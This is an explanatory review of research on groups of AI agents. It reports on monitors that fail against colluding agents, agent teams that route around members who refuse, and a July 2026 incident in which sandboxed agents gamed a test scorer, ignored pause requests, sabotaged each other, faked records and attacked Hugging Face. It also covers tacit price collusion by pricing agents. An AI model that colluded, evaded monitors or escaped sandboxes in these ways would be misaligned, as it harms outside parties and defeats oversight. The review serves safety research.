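*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1). Only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline that the organisers called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

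The organisers interpret this cautiously. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during practice than in the final, which suggests the teams had tuned them to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes wrote text unrelated to the task. The contest is good evidence that social strategies that work in familiar situations can fail in new ones, but poor evidence of how well a much stronger model would cooperate in 2026.

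### What defences cost, and what they miss

Agents that trust each other are useful but easy to deceive. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this tension in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Early in each run, the researchers sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the group destroy its equipment. When an agent believed the message, it passed it on in its own words. With no defence, 42 of 180 runs ended in disaster.

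Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One was a safety instruction. The other, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each had a passive version, which taught agents to refuse, and an active version, which also taught them to resist the spread of the message. To measure whether the defences made agents less willing to help, the researchers counted how often they complied with odd but harmless requests. The table averages the results for five OpenAI models from 2024.

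| Defence | Runs that avoided disaster | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer, but agents refused harmless requests about three to four times as often. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o's acceptance rate for harmless requests fell from 92 percent to 17 percent under the active instruction. The vaccines did not increase such refusals on average, so the "tax" in the paper's title depends on the defence. But the vaccines were less reliable across models, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini.

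The researchers acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. A human technician who questioned a strange order might be a better colleague for doing so. The attacks were also simple, and all seven agents belonged to one laboratory, which could give them all the same vaccine. Companies whose agents interact in a market can't do this to each other's agents.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes Schroeder de Witt, presents an open-source framework for testing groups of agents. It is built on Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software. Because testing against a single attack in a single setting can't show whether a defence works in general, the framework lets researchers change the attack while keeping the defence fixed, or the reverse. They can also vary which agents communicate with each other and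 what each agent remembers. The tasks include web browsing, programming, desktop work, customer service and the allocation of shared resources.

Hagag and colleagues compared four defences. A safety instruction tells agents to be careful. A monitor is a second model that judges each action with no memory of earlier ones. A guardian is a monitor that has this memory. In the dual-model design, a separate model summarises outside material so that the agent doesn't read it directly. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

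| Defence | User asks for harmful web actions | One compromised agent in a programming group | Two colluding agents in a programming group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Safety instruction | 7% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-model design | 9% | 48% | 24% |

The monitor stopped most attacks by a single compromised agent but had no measurable effect on attacks by a colluding pair. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look innocent on their own and cause harm only in combination. Agents can also communicate covertly, sometimes as an unintended result of training. The differences between defences in the last column are all within the margin of error, so a modest benefit is still possible, but it would be far smaller than the monitor's effect on a single attacker. The first column is not comparable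 with the other two, because the researchers chose the most vulnerable model for each kind of task.

The defences had different drawbacks here too. The dual-model design reduced the share of programming problems that agents solved by about 9 percentage points, with or without an attack. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 percent of harmless tasks, but the agents usually tried again and finished. Making the monitor less strict removed these false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12 to 30 percent.

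The attacks were fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues warn probably makes the defences look better than they are. A real attacker would notice the monitor and adapt. They also found that in a test that assigned software jobs, colluding agents gained no measurable advantage over honest ones, so there was little to defend against.

### Is it really multi-agent?

La Malfa and colleagues think that much of this research uses the name of an older field, multi-agent systems, without its substance. One of them, Michael Wooldridge, has worked in that field since the 1990s. They first object that developers train language models alone, to answer users, and then expect them to act socially. In many supposed multi-agent systems, a fixed script determines when each model speaks, or the system simply takes a majority vote. If three models each answer correctly 80 percent of the time, independently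 of one another, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time without any cooperation between the models.

They also object that most of the roughly 110 papers they surveyed used text environments that change in discrete steps. Real agents act at the same time, and one may receive new data before it has dealt with the last batch. Engineers of older multi-agent systems developed ways to handle this decades ago, along with structured languages that are less ambiguous than English. Finally, La Malfa and colleagues complain that researchers describe "emergent" behavior without measuring it, which makes real coordination hard to tell from coincidence.

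These criticisms apply unevenly to the experiments above. Peigné's laboratory agents ran in parallel and queued their messages instead of simply taking turns. ORBIT works in turns, a limitation that Hagag and colleagues acknowledge, but it lets agents use real software and quantifies their failures. GovSim and Concordia fit the criticism better because both take place entirely in text. The complaint about training matters most for safety. If models learned to cooperate and compete during training, as La Malfa and colleagues recommend, findings about today's models might not apply to their successors.

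### From lists of risks to causes

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that neither lists of possible failures, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation's, nor observations of actual failures in groups of agents identify the causes. For example, a thousand agents on a social network might all promote the same false story because they copy one another, because they run on the same model, or because the site put the story at the top of the page, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

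Pierucci and colleagues propose a five-stage method. Researchers pick a risk, write exact interaction rules that might produce it, and build a simulation to see whether it appears. They then test changes that might prevent it, and finally compare the results with data from real deployments. In the paper's example, agents read a shared news feed, and the researchers separately vary the number of likes each item shows and its position on the page. If agents crowd around an item only when they can see its likes, hiding the likes is a promising remedy, and a site could do this without retraining any agent.

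The method borrows a rule from social scientists who build computer models of societies: to explain a pattern, one must be able to produce it from the behavior of simulated individuals. Doing so shows that certain conditions are enough to produce the pattern, but other conditions might produce it in the real world, which is why the last stage matters. Language models add a further difficulty because nobody fully understands how they work. In Rehm's voting game, one sentence of the prompt could change the outcome completely, so a record of every rule of the game would still be incomplete without the full prompt.

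### What a realistic testbed would need

The funders' joint call says that stylised games and simulated societies have taught researchers a lot but have important limitations. It asks for testbeds in which agents built on the most advanced models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. A testbed should also be:

- large enough to hold a realistic number and variety of agents;
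- faithful to how advanced agents behave;
- clear about which real situations its results apply to;
- secure enough for researchers to study dangerous behavior without letting it out;
- reproducible, so that others can compare methods.

Some of these aims conflict. If one advanced agent costs $5 a day to run, a thousand of them cost $150,000 for a month, and repeating the experiment 20 times costs $3 million. The funders suggest using smaller models that imitate the advanced ones. That would make large experiments affordable, but the smaller models have to behave like the advanced ones in the unusual situations that researchers want to study. Experiments are also hard to reproduce when a company can change or withdraw the model they used.

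Simple games still have the advantage that researchers can calculate the best possible result. In GovSim this is the best sustainable catch, and in ORBIT's allocation tasks the researchers can also measure how far agents fall short of the best result. Realistic tasks rarely have a known best answer, so Hagag and colleagues used a language model to judge many of them. It agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 samples. It makes sense to use games to find possible causes and realistic environments to check whether those causes still matter.

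*WeClawArena* (2026) is a step toward such environments and is much closer to a multi-principal system than a simulation of five identical fishermen. Its agents belong to different users, and they trade, bargain or work on software together while each protects its own user's secrets. In the trading task, for example, a group has to vote on an investment without revealing members' private strategies, and the coordinator may act only after the recorded votes allow it.

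The hardest requirement is knowing which real situations the results apply to. A simulated market that crashes in a third of its runs is alarming only if similar real markets behave the same way, and checking that requires records of how deployed agents interact. The companies that run the agents hold those records, and many have promised their customers that they will delete them.

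## Do groups of agents fail in ways that tests of single agents miss

Experiments on groups of agents are expensive and hard to interpret, so it matters whether they reveal anything that tests of single agents would miss. Most safety researchers still prioritize single systems, and they have good arguments for doing so.

### The case for starting with one system

A misaligned model can do serious damage without interacting with another agent. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and decides to hack the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. Preventing this doesn't require a theory of how groups of agents behave. Making single agents safe also seems to come first logically, because a contract between two agents does little good if each is deceiving its own principal.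 If the agents are honest and capable, they might draw up a good contract without anyone's help.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of this approach. It sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harms large enough to damage humanity, and it describes four areas of risk. In misuse, a person tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its action will cause harm. Structural risks are harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The two purchasing agents that both pad their orders are a small example of a structural risk.

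Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope for two reasons. The category is much larger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own remedy. The remedies are also often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. Neither reason implies that structural risks are small. Shah and colleagues also exclude mistakes, partly because they expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, but they make no such claim about structural risks. Leaving out structural risks is better read as a proposal to divide the work, in which a company starts with what it can change. Allan Dafoe, who led *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, is one of the paper's co-authors.

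Shah and colleagues add that work on single systems helps with structural risks too. If developers can train a model to meet any target they choose, a government can require behavior that would be hard to define in exact rules.

A bolder argument is that aligned agents will solve coordination problems for us. DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk comes close to this view, since he expects very advanced AIs to find ways of avoiding catastrophic conflict. Two purchasing agents that faithfully serve their companies could advise them to put down deposits and order honestly. But they could also advise them to form a cartel against the supplier, since neither agent works for the supplier. They would also still need someone to enforce the deal, and Shah and colleagues say a developer can't easily provide the institutions for that.

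The last argument is that most agent teams today serve one principal. In a research system described by Anthropic, for example, a lead agent directs several subagents. If such a team misbehaves, its owner can change it. This makes research on multi-principal systems less urgent, but it doesn't show that the owner can predict the team's behavior by testing one member.

### Shah's reasons for backing research on groups

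Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on AGI safety and alignment, wants researchers to study groups of agents as well as single agents. He told *MIT Technology Review* in June 2026 that he sees a new class of risk in agents that work without human oversight and take instructions from other agents (Heaven, 2026, *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*). He compared groups of agents to human institutions, which can do things that no individual can. He thought it would be a few more months before the economy contained enough agents for the risks to become a real concern, and he wanted researchers to start before then. He also said that multi-agent safety wasn't really a research field yet, and that academics can look further ahead than company laboratories.

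This is consistent with the 2025 paper, which left structural risks to others. Google DeepMind is now helping to pay others to study them. But the comparison with institutions raises some doubt about the earlier plan. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that if computing power and research effort grow gradually, AI's general capabilities won't suddenly leap ahead. A developer can then test each model, fix what is wrong and move on to a slightly stronger one. In their 2026 funding announcement, Google DeepMind and its partners warn that large groups of agents may suddenly acquire new collective capabilities. If that is right, a company could test a model, correctly find it safe, and then cross a dangerous threshold by running more copies of it.

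### The same model, alone and in a team

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents built on the same model, then scored both on business results and ethics.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy. Shen and colleagues based them on large enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies, so each task had a profitable option that a regulator had already challenged. In one, a regional bank wants more customers and higher margins, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced one proposal. A language model then scored the proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted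 from Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

The other two tasks were for software teams and needed no judge, because the researchers could run the finished programs. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

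On average, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics in the consulting tasks. Some of this gap came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random single-agent proposal would score higher on ethics than a random team proposal about 87 percent of the time. In a task about increasing use of a social media service, the single agent averaged 6.53 and the team 3.41. In a task about selling painkillers, the averages were 5.16 and 3.42.

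Shen and colleagues give two explanations. Agents that work on a narrow part of a problem lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and agents that behave well fail to correct those that don't. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Working around refusals like this can make a team more likely to carry out a bad request than any of its members would be alone. Suppose each of ten agents would refuse a bad request half the time, independently of the others. If the team works around any member that refuses, it turns the request down only when all ten refuse, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts.

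Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the result doesn't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. An AI judge scored the consulting tasks, although human ratings of 74 proposals showed the same gap and agreed moderately well with the judge. The researchers tested five models and claim only that such cases exist, not that every model has the problem. Their comparison also changes several things at once, including the number of agents, their roles and how they divide the task. But they asked the single agent to imagine a discussion between the same roles, so role-playing is less likely to explain the gap.

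Even so, this is strong evidence that tests of one agent can mislead about how a team will behave. It also weakens the hope that several aligned agents will correct one another, since simple forms of review did not close the gap. The ORBIT experiment described earlier suggests that single-agent tests can also mislead about security, because a monitor that stopped most attacks by one compromised agent had no measurable effect on a colluding pair.

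There is less evidence that groups suddenly become more capable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a coordinated swarm with agents that each search a separate part of a program for security holes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that the two approaches found similar numbers of holes after adjusting for the amount of text they processed. More agents found more holes, but coordination added little. Anderson thinks coordination would matter more in a real attack, because a group can do more before the defenders respond and one agent can tell another what to look for.

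Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals, in a four-hour experiment that gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anderson reports that agents often tried to stop each other, and that some resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. A test of one agent would never show this because there would be no other agent to attack. The missing comparison is with an agent whose work keeps disappearing for some other reason, such as a faulty backup program. If it responded just as aggressively, the problem would be how agents react to obstacles in general and would have little to do with other agents.

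### Agents that met outside a planned experiment

*Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study described earlier, put agents in a live laboratory. Shapira and her colleagues call it exploratory, and human researchers supplied much of the pressure on the agents. The study had no matching set of isolated agents for comparison, so it can't show how much being in a group contributed to the failures.

Anderson describes two incidents involving groups more directly. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the campaign into innocent-looking tasks for separate subagents. Jones and colleagues had demonstrated a similar weakness in 2024. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. During that testing, the model also pressured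 a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much more is known about a larger incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. The company left off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

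Some of the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the specified weakness can't produce the flag. The trouble began on 8 July, when an agent with such a task noticed signs of other agents on a shared server and left a request for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

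Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got them. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.

The agents divided up this work. One became a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Agents also interfered with each other, ignored requests to pause and sometimes came into open conflict.

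The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent showed that it could obtain files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours. About 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined.

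OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that declined. A few left after recognising that the attack was unethical, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson had said there was no evidence that any agent tried to stop the group, but he wrote before he could take that report into account.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good records. They read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they estimate that this covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They used these records to give preliminary answers about how the group formed, how it divided its work and why agents joined the attack.

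The investigators are less confident that they understand this incident than simpler ones. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much text to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The copies made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could have lied without anyone noticing. The agents had also created false records in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

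The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions: how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

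### One flaw in many copies?

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. If that model tended to cheat when stuck, this single flaw could explain why 700 agents misbehaved. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the incident would then count mainly as misalignment rather than a structural risk, because better alignment of one model would have prevented most of it.

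OpenAI's technical report contains a good deal of evidence for this view. None of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning. Both patterns suggest that frustration with a hopeless task came before any influence from other agents.

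Single agents had done similar things before the group existed. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open some files it needed tried to break through to the internet on its own. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no way to do so, so it took control of its computer instead. Training rewarded it for succeeding, which made similar behavior more likely.

Ordinary precautions for single agents might also have been enough. OpenAI says the model's tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also says its existing monitors, which read each agent's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are the company's own claims, made with hindsight, but they are plausible because the agents wrote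 openly about what they were doing. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring as a second line of defence in case a system turns out to be misaligned.

There is also evidence that the group made things worse. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused after deciding it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Its model, task and tools had not changed. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. It thinks the agents' habit of seeking each other out began with training for authorised teamwork.

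Wijk and colleagues believe the group also reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. Some of the group's experiments required one agent to sacrifice its own run while others watched what happened, which a lone agent can't do. They say they can't tell how much the coordination helped overall and how much it distracted the agents. The group was looking for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one.

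The 90 percent figure doesn't prove peer pressure. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so if there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of them. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore the ones most likely to join an attack. The sudden rush on 11 July is also ambiguous. Hundreds of agents may have copied their peers, or each may have learned of a useful opportunity and made the same decision independently.

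Anderson distinguishes two kinds of group effect. Contact with the group may make each agent behave worse, as the "GO" message seems to have done. Or each agent may stay the same while the group behaves worse than its members, as when a consulting team works around members that refuse. Training agents to distrust instructions from strangers could help with the first problem, and OpenAI has started to do this. Such training would do little for the second, which depends on how the group makes decisions.

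Anderson also warns that if something in a shared environment, such as a widely used website or a company's codebase, can lead one copy of a model to misbehave, it may affect thousands of copies at once. A safety test that finds no hidden, lasting goal in the model would not rule this out. He therefore wants monitors to come from a different model family than the agents they watch.

### An experiment that could tell the difference

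Counting incidents can't separate the two explanations, because rare flaws are likely to appear in any large population. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking an outside system when it works alone. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one will attack is 70 percent, even with no group effect. A test of 20 agents would probably miss the flaw, but testing more agents individually would address that.

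In a better experiment, researchers would give copies of one model the same impossible tasks inside a sealed network where every target is fake. They would randomly assign the agents to four conditions and count how many attack a system outside their task. The rates in this table are invented.

| Condition | Agents that attack | What the increase would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a normal allowance for reasoning | 2% | (starting point) |
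| Alone, with a much larger allowance | 6% | Persistence |
| The same, plus a document containing the message board's discoveries | 25% | Useful information |
| The same, but with the discoveries coming from live agents that can make requests | 60% | Influence from other agents |

With these results, 35 of the 58 extra percentage points would come from contact with other agents, and developers who tested only single agents would badly underestimate the danger. If the last two rates were both 25 percent, the other agents would matter only as a source of information. A developer could then test for the problem by giving the document to a single agent.

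A second check would be to repeat the experiment with many separate groups. Suppose 30 percent of agents attack on average, in groups of 100. If each agent decides independently, most groups will have between 21 and 39 attackers. If agents follow one another, some groups may have almost none and others almost 100, with the same average. The Hugging Face incident involved only one group, so it can't show which pattern is typical. Each group would need a different set of tasks, because one especially frustrating task could also lead a whole group to attack.

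The researchers could also replace half the agents with ones built on another company's model. If the remaining agents behaved much better, that would suggest that copies of a model are unusually ready to trust each other. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents on the message board immediately understood very short messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models.

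Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the model most responsible for the attack. The investigators had no access to it, and OpenAI says it has blocked its own researchers from using it too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is publicly available and would be a reasonable substitute. OpenAI's existing test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym could provide the measurements. The comparison with isolated agents is essential. The Gradient Institute likewise recommends that organisations running groups of agents use suitable baselines, along with tests that expose agents to greater risks in stages.

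### What one company's agents can't show

All the agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to OpenAI and were working to pass the same test. Hugging Face, the victim, had no agent bargaining on its behalf. The incident was collusion in the Cooperative AI Foundation's terms, because the agents cooperated when the people in charge did not want them to. It therefore supports concern about groups of agents, but it provides little direct evidence about multi-principal systems, whose agents act for different people or organizations.

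Agents that work for rival companies might never form a group like the one in this incident, because they have less reason to share discoveries or sacrifice their own tasks for each other. But if they did, the group would probably be harder to stop. OpenAI could end every run, lock away the model and hand over the transcripts because it controlled all the agents. If they had belonged to 40 companies, no single company could have done any of this for the whole group. Even with that control, OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that had begun nine days earlier.

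Researchers could extend the same experiment to test the first half of that argument by telling some agents that the others work for a competitor, and rewarding them for outperforming it, to see whether they still join in. Companies have published few tests of even the simpler kind. Anderson found only two examples in the system cards that accompany new models: some basic measurements of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

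## Does making agents better at cooperating make them better at colluding

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries, divided up work and sometimes sacrificed their own runs for the group. Researchers in cooperative AI want agents to have these abilities for better purposes, because cooperation prevents waste and conflict. But the same abilities could help agents act together against customers, rivals or the people who oversee them.

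Dafoe and colleagues raised this worry themselves in 2020. Learning what a partner needs also shows an agent where that partner is weak, and the skill of making believable offers also helps it tell believable lies. Cooperation that benefits everyone involved may still harm others, as when online reputation systems help criminals trade with one another.

They still hypothesized that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits the people who take part, and they expect that benefit to outweigh the harm to outsiders in most cases. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched.

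This argument is weaker for collusion than for coercion. Sellers' agents may improve while their customers still shop by hand, and then nothing offsets the sellers' gains. Giving the customers agents may not be enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso (2026) on how shopping platforms and sellers can each learn, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

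### Skills that help more than they harm

The usual response to the risk that cooperative skills also help agents collude is differential development, which means advancing the skills that help more than they harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a guide for grant applicants, warns that many capabilities are "dual-use" and favours research that can tell good uses from bad ones. *Cooperative AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post for beginners, accepts that the field studies dangerous skills but argues that others are developing them anyway. That argument is fair for persuasion, which improves as models improve, but less convincing for tools that the field itself promotes, such as binding contracts between agents.

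Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some skills might favour cooperation over coercion. One is the ability to make commitments that need everyone's consent, such as legal contracts, because nobody would consent to being threatened. But a cartel is also an agreement between willing parties, and the customers who pay its higher prices have no say in it. So a skill that favours cooperation over coercion can still help agents collude.

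The two purchasing agents show why skill at cooperating can't prevent collusion by itself. Each company gains as much from the low-bidding cartel, which harms the supplier, as from honest ordering, which harms nobody. An agent that considers only its own company's payoff has no reason to prefer honest ordering, so greater skill at reaching mutual gains should make both outcomes more likely. For that skill to increase honest ordering without also increasing collusion, the agent has to care about the supplier or somebody has to impose a rule from outside.

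Caring about the supplier is a propensity, in Tilli's term, or a disposition, in other researchers', rather than a capability. But dispositions can be dual-use too. Hammond and colleagues note that learning agents cooperate better in social dilemmas if they care more about future rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* adds that a cooperative agent must not be easy to exploit, since few people would deploy one that always gives way. Patience and a readiness to retaliate meet both requirements, but two sellers also need them to keep prices high.

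### How two sellers can keep prices high without talking

Suppose sellers A and B offer similar products that each cost $1 to make. Each week, each of 100 customers buys from A, from B or from neither. For a seller that charges *p*, let *x* = e^(4(2 − *p*)), which falls as the price rises. Seller A then sells 100*x*<sub>A</sub>/(*x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub> + 1) units, and B's sales follow the same rule. Apart from scale, this is the market used in the two best-known experiments on pricing agents.

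| Weekly prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.0 | $20.2 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92. If the sellers' agents met only once, $1.92 would not last, because each could earn more by undercutting the other.

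But the agents compete every week. Suppose A's agent expects that after any price cut, both agents will charge $1.47 for one week and then return to $1.92. Cutting its price to $1.66 would gain it $7.3 this week and lose it $11.5 the next, so it keeps its price at $1.92. B's agent reasons the same way. The two agents never exchange a message, but customers pay 31 percent more than the competitive price and buy 73 units a week instead of 94. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

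### From trial and error to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of estimated profits for each price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the result. Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they started with no information about the market.

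The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0 percent (the competitive level) to 100 percent (the monopoly level). Pairs of programs reached 70 to 90 percent, depending on how they learned. Their main example reached 85 percent, which would give each seller in the table above about $32 a week. The figure fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

High prices could mean the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered after five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted or removed their memory of past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared. These results are good evidence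 that retaliation kept prices up.

The programs learned slowly, though. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models removed this obstacle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their competitor was a machine. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

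Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. One version repeated the importance of profit, and another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to considerably higher prices and brought profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version could also state, when asked, that lower prices sell more. A company could therefore raise prices through a harmless-looking instruction, perhaps without realising it.

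Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The paper's August 2026 version reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

### When collusion breaks down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a failed replication. It reports similar experiments with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. Two identical, patient agents colluded, but many of the differences that would exist between real companies weakened the collusion.

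| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full data on rivals' past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
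| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first two rows confirm that patience can be useful or harmful. It could keep the purchasing agents honest in their monthly orders, but here it raised prices by 22 percent.

Some of these results held up when conditions changed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, and a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also report that their results hold when the two firms use different pricing agents. Mixing algorithms may therefore reduce collusion only if the particular algorithms cannot interpret each other's signals.

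Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a later analysis of the German petrol stations, which found that margins in two-seller markets rose when both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This pattern fits collusion better than it fits more skilful pricing. Keppo and colleagues say that no similar public data exists for language models because companies started using them for pricing too recently.

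### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a market so that self-interested agents produce a good result. For example, an online marketplace could show the cheaper seller's product more prominently. Suppose this brings seller A 10 extra sales when it undercuts B by charging $1.66. A's gain from the price cut rises from $7.3 to $13.9, which is more than the $11.5 it loses if B's agent retaliates for a week. The price cut is now worthwhile, unless the retaliation lasts two weeks.

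Researchers have proposed several such remedies, but Keppo and colleagues point out that these target Q-learning programs. A language-model agent might respond to the new rule by planning a longer price war. The marketplace may also have no reason to act if it takes a percentage of each sale.

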